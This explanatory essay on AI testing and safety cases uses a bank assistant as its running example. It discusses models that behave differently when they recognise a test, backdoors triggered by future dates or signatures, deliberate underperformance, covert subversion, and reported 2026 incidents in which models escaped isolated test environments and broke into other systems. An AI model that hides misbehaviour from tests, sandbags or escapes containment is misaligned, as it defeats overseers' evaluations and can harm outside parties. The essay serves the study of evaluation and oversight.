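Replaying real conversations can lead a model to mistake more tests for real use, and it doesn't have to work every time. If the bank's assistant treated 5% of replayed conversations as real, 10,000 tests would produce five failures on average, with a more than 99% chance of at least one. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified replayed and real conversations as tests at almost the same rate, so 5% seems a modest target for ordinary chat.

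Tests are harder to hide from agents, because simulated tools may return inconsistent results. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that these inconsistencies can reveal a test even when it starts from a real conversation. That conversation can also carry traces of the model that wrote it. Li and colleagues found that the identity of this model explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like real transcripts seemed. The share stayed between 8% and 11% even after another model had rewritten up to nine of the last messages.

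A model that can't recognise every test will sometimes misbehave in one, which leaves a small failure rate that testers could measure. Importance sampling or extrapolation might reveal it with fewer tests. Whether these methods work depends on how the model mistakes tests for real use. Suppose an assistant discloses a balance only when a conversation contains very strong signs of real use, which appear in one real conversation in 100 and one test in a million. It can't distinguish tests from real use in any other conversation. Its AUROC for telling the two apart would be about 0.505, barely better than guessing, yet it would fail 10,000 times as often in use as in tests. Poor recognition on average is therefore weak evidence that κ is small.

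With access to a model's internals, testers can increase w directly by adjusting activations until the model treats a test as real. This depends on the model distinguishing tests from deployment internally, which *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* finds in at least some layers of every model it studied. The method worked on Hua and colleagues' model. On Opus 4.6, however, thezvi reports that it reduced what the model said about tests but, at least by some measures, had little effect on its unspoken awareness.

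Srivastava proves that a probe, a detector that reads z from the activations, can be enough to estimate the harm in real use, given a sample of real inputs and known error rates for the probe. If the probe is right 90% of the time in each context, Srivastava's formula gives about 1.5 million samples to estimate the harm to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If the bank can run and grade the assistant on the same real inputs, it needs only about 18,000 by a standard bound. A probe is more useful for finding which condition changes the model's behaviour, so that the bank can build tests around that condition.

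### Triggers that depend on later facts

Suppose the assistant behaves well until a certain date or event and then starts to disclose balances. It doesn't have to distinguish tests from real use, because it behaves well in both until then. Replayed conversations all come from before the change, so the trigger has probability zero among them, and κ is infinite. A year of real use without failures would be no better evidence.

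Such a failure could be an ordinary fault. Many older programs stored years as two digits and couldn't distinguish 2000 from 1900. Similarly, an assistant might mishandle a form that the bank introduces next year. Testers can look for such faults by changing the date in the assistant's instructions, moving the system clock forward or drafting the new form early.

A trigger that depends on an event is harder to test. If the event happens after the model's training data end, the model's weights contain no record of it, so the model can detect it only from context. Testers could set off the trigger with convincing news reports of, say, a bank merger that hasn't happened. They would have to think of the merger first, though, and a model with web access might find no other site that mentions it. Hilton's proposal to describe future inputs instead of writing them could help, but it needs an estimator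 that doesn't yet exist for large models.

A model may be able to verify a trigger that testers can't forge. For example, a malicious developer could plant a backdoor that responds to a digital signature, keep the signing key, and publish a signed message a year after release. Until then, testers could neither find the signature in replayed conversations nor create one themselves. The bank would have to rely on knowing who trained the model and how, or on limits outside the model, such as a verified lookup tool.

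Monitoring can still limit the damage if single failures are tolerable, but it would come too late to prevent a single catastrophic one. If the assistant began to disclose balances in 1% of its replies, it would make about 330 disclosures on the first day. A bank that checked one reply in 100 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them that day, and could then switch the assistant off.

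## How can evidence about several threats support one claim?

The bank now has random tests of its assistant on ordinary messages, a proof about the lookup tool and a red team's notes, but none of these covers every threat. To decide whether to launch, the bank needs an argument that combines them, which engineers call a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured and defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The bank's case would therefore cover this assistant on this website, and another bank couldn't reuse it unchanged.

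A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as a rule that connects what we know or assume to the claim. Suppose the evidence is 3 million ordinary messages without a failure, and the claim is that at most one ordinary message in a million discloses a balance. The argument is the rule of three, plus the assumptions that the tests were independent, resembled real use and had a reliable grader. When the argument is written out, anyone who doubts the claim can point to the step they reject.

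### From unacceptable outcomes to evidence

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapt the method, which six British industries already use, to AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Their six steps also work for the bank:

1. Define the system and the decision. The bank is deciding whether to offer the assistant, with its lookup tool, output filter and support staff, to logged-in customers for one month.
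2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes. "The assistant is safe" becomes "no customer learns another customer's balance", along with the ways this could happen.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, such as that only the customer can log in to an account.
4. Divide the system into parts that are small enough to analyse.
5. Argue that each part is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone.
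6. Argue the same for combinations of parts. An assistant that writes a balance in words could defeat a filter that searches for digits.

For the fifth step, Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument. The inability argument is that the system couldn't cause the outcome in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. The control argument is that it couldn't do so given the restrictions around it. The trustworthiness argument is that it could cause the outcome but reliably won't. In a deference argument, people rely on the judgement of an AI adviser that has proved at least as credible as human experts.

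A low failure rate in random tests supports a trustworthiness argument. Clymer and colleagues consider such arguments hard to justify because the inputs may change and some failures are too rare to appear in tests.

The writer of a safety case can also leave out a threat, and its assessors may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern after investigating the crash of a Nimrod MR2, a British military aircraft. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that outside experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and that regulators read both cases.

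### How developers have used safety cases

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage by its models, partly to practise for a future safety case. It called this a risk report because it wasn't claiming to have reached a predetermined level of risk. A later report on Claude Opus 4.6 covered eight routes to harm, including hidden flaws in code and deliberate underperformance on safety research. According to *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), Anthropic named the factors that reduce the risk on each route and estimated their strength.

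thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic's report of August 2026 leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* proposes a section called "Risks Not Considered", in which Anthropic would give its reason for each omission. The bank could do the same, and readers could then tell a threat it had judged minor from one it had overlooked.

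OpenAI has applied the form to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that the guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run.

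In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
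- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If monitors couldn't detect the reasoning behind subversion, the absence of known attempts during internal use would be much weaker evidence.

### A combined bound for the bank

Suppose the bank divides its messages into three groups, so that every message belongs to exactly one. As in the three-query example, the overall failure probability is the average of the groups' failure rates, weighted by each group's share of messages. An upper bound on each group's rate therefore gives an upper bound on the overall probability.

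| Group | Share of messages | Evidence | Upper bound on failure rate | Disclosures per million messages, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 98.9% | No failures in 3 million tests | 10^−6 | 0.99 |
| Unusual contexts | 1% | No failures in 30,000 tests | 10^−4 | 1 |
| Attackers | 0.1% | Nothing that gives a usable bound | 1 | 1,000 |

The total is about 1,002 per million messages, or 10^−3, and attackers account for 99.8% of it. If the bank ran 30 million ordinary tests instead of 3 million, the total would fall only to about 1,001. The bound for attackers is 1, the highest possible probability, because the bank has no evidence that rules it out. This does not mean that every attack is expected to succeed.

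The two tested bounds each hold with 95% confidence. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5% + 5% = 10%, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. For 95% joint confidence, the bank could calculate each bound at 97.5%, which raises the multiplier in the rule of three from 3 to about 3.7. The first two rows would then add up to about 2.5 disclosures per million messages instead of 2.

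These confidence levels don't cover the shares, which are also assumptions. If attackers sent 0.5% of messages, the total would be about 5,000 per million. If the bank had people read 3,000 random messages and none came from an attacker, it could claim with 95% confidence that attackers send at most 0.1% of messages. But the readers could miss competent fraudsters, who write messages that look ordinary, and news of a successful attack would attract more attackers.

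Weighting by shares works because the groups don't overlap. If the same message could cause a disclosure by several routes, such as a wrong lookup or a balance in an uploaded document, the bank would add the routes' probabilities without weighting them, as it did for repeated attempts.

The bank's bound on the failure rate also has to be low enough to support its claim. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a safety case might show that the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period of use is below a threshold, for example 0.1%. To keep the chance of any disclosure below 0.1% in a month of a million messages, the bank would need a failure rate of about 10^−9 per message. The evidence in the table is consistent with two expected disclosures a month, even without attackers.

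### Evidence that is not a frequency

The bank can still learn something about attackers. Suppose three testers who know the assistant's instructions attack it for 400 hours. They find 50 ways to extract a balance with the output filter off, and five of these still work with it on. The cheapest of the five costs £2,000 in time and software. These invented results are useful evidence, but none of them measures how often the assistant would fail in use.

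Like an open-ended audit, the 400 hours of searching can't establish an upper bound on the failure rate. But the bank can compare the testers with the attackers it expects. If the testers had more skill, time and information than the attackers, a fraudster is less likely to think of an attack the testers missed. Clymer and colleagues note that a red team has advantages because it knows the defences and can refine its attacks more easily.

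The £2,000 is only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack, because someone might find one that costs £20. A fraudster who expects to earn £50 from one balance wouldn't spend £2,000 on the attack. But if the same method works on 1,000 victims, it costs only £2 per victim.

The filter blocked 45 of the 50 attacks, or 90%, but the attackers' bound should stay at 1 because attackers don't choose at random from the testers' list. Once they know which five attacks work, they will use only those, and the filter will stop none of them. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would wrongly reduce the total in the table from 1,002 to about 102 per million.

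Someone could instead supply a personal estimate, such as a 5% chance that an attacker's message succeeds, provided the bank labels it as a judgement. The total would then be about 52 per million, but 96% of it would come from that judgement, so the bank could no longer attach a 90% confidence level to the result. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* similarly criticises the common practice of drafting safety cases as strict logical arguments when the evidence is fuzzy and combining it requires degrees of belief. Anthropic's rough ratings of strength help, but readers can still disagree about them.

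The clearest report would present the two kinds of evidence separately. It could state that messages from people who aren't attacking cause at most about two disclosures per million, and that the bank has no estimate of the rate for attackers. It would then describe the testers' access, the 400 hours, the five attacks that still work and what the cheapest one costs.

### Barnett and Thiergart on the assumptions behind tests

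Many AI safety cases rely on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help to make a biological weapon. Evaluators can't test this directly, so they set safer proxy tasks. If the model fails these even with help, they infer that it can't do the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify three assumptions behind that inference:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
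- A model that can't do the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous task.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full relevant abilities.

The second assumption fails if the model can perform the dangerous task without performing the proxy task. For example, the bank might test whether the assistant confirms that a person has an account, reasoning that it must do so before disclosing that person's balance. But the assistant could disclose a balance by summarising an uploaded statement, without first confirming that the person has an account.

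Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. Developers often look for precursors, which are weaker abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors do appear first, and early enough for a scheduled test to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, except where publication would help attackers, and to have outside experts review them. Regulators could stop development if the justifications were inadequate. The proposal is demanding because Barnett and Thiergart also think that many of the assumptions can't be justified well today. Even if regulators couldn't stop development, a published list of assumptions would let readers see what a test result depends on.

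In their second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why tests establish lower bounds on capability but not upper ones. A model that completes a task shows that it can do at least that much, but one that fails might succeed with further training, better prompts or different scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work). They give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of a set of memory-handling flaws in software in one test. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts.

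This doesn't contradict the bank's upper bound on its failure rate, because that bound concerns one fixed system and one distribution of messages. Barnett and Thiergart accept statistical predictions about tasks from the same set as the test. A capability, by contrast, is the most a model can do under any way of using it, including methods nobody has invented, and no sample represents those.

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse of existing models. If evaluators are better than attackers at getting a model to do dangerous things, the evaluators' failure is evidence that attackers will fail too. Access to versions without safety training may give evaluators that advantage, but they lose it if someone steals the weights. For a model that acts on its own, evaluators would have to be as good at drawing out the model's skills as the model is at using them, and the model might deliberately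 underperform.

Their conclusion seems too strong for very weak models. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2, a language model from 2019, unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They point out that developers can show a margin of safety by testing easier versions of a dangerous task. The margin has to be large because scaffolding can improve so much, and it shrinks as models become more capable.

### Evidence from outside the tests

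One reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that a safety case can rest on more than tests of the model. The clearest example is the proof about the bank's lookup tool, which holds no matter how capable the assistant is. The proof also helps with the largest row of the table by closing one of the attackers' main routes.

OpenAI also combines four layers of protection to reduce dependence on any one of them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what the model can reach.

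The reply has limits because most control arguments still depend on capability tests. To show that a model can't escape a sandbox or deceive a monitor, developers have to test whether it can, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that no method exists. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues base control arguments on nearly the same subclaims as inability arguments. Barnett and Thiergart call evaluations valuable and object only to making them the main way of ensuring safety, so the reply is largely compatible with their position.

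### When a claim lapses

A safety case holds only while its evidence and assumptions apply to the system in use. Different changes affect different parts of the bank's case:

| Change | What no longer holds | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model | Failure rates from the old version | New tests, though the proof about an unchanged lookup tool still holds |
| A tool for making payments | The list of unacceptable outcomes | New threat models and new test messages |
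| Many new business customers | The shares, and perhaps the reference distribution | New shares, and tests of unfamiliar kinds of message |
| Fraudsters log in with stolen passwords | The assumption that only the customer can log in | A review of every claim that uses the assumption |

If unusual contexts grew from 1% to 10% of messages but remained of the same kind, the old tests would still be valid and only the calculation would change. The contribution of these contexts would rise from 1 to 10 disclosures per million. A new kind of context would need its own tests.

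Clymer and colleagues recommend that a safety case cover a fixed period, after which regulators reassess it, and that auditors withdraw approval immediately if new evidence invalidates it. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. These triggers matter more than the six-month schedule, since a bank that added a payments integration in January couldn't wait until June to review its case.

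A false assumption about scope can undermine many claims at once. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reported that in mid-2026, models from several developers left test environments that were supposed to be isolated and in some cases broke into other organisations' systems. The tests were thought harmless to outsiders because of that isolation, so the escapes cast doubt on the same assumption in every other test that relied on similar barriers, including those in which nothing had gone wrong.

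OpenAI responded by pausing research-cluster work that let frontier models run code or use tools with possible internet access, then assessed individual workloads before allowing them to resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, a model in training got past the network isolation again, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research systems. If they fail, that is evidence about how much effort an escape would take, but it is not an estimate of the probability that the next model will stay inside.
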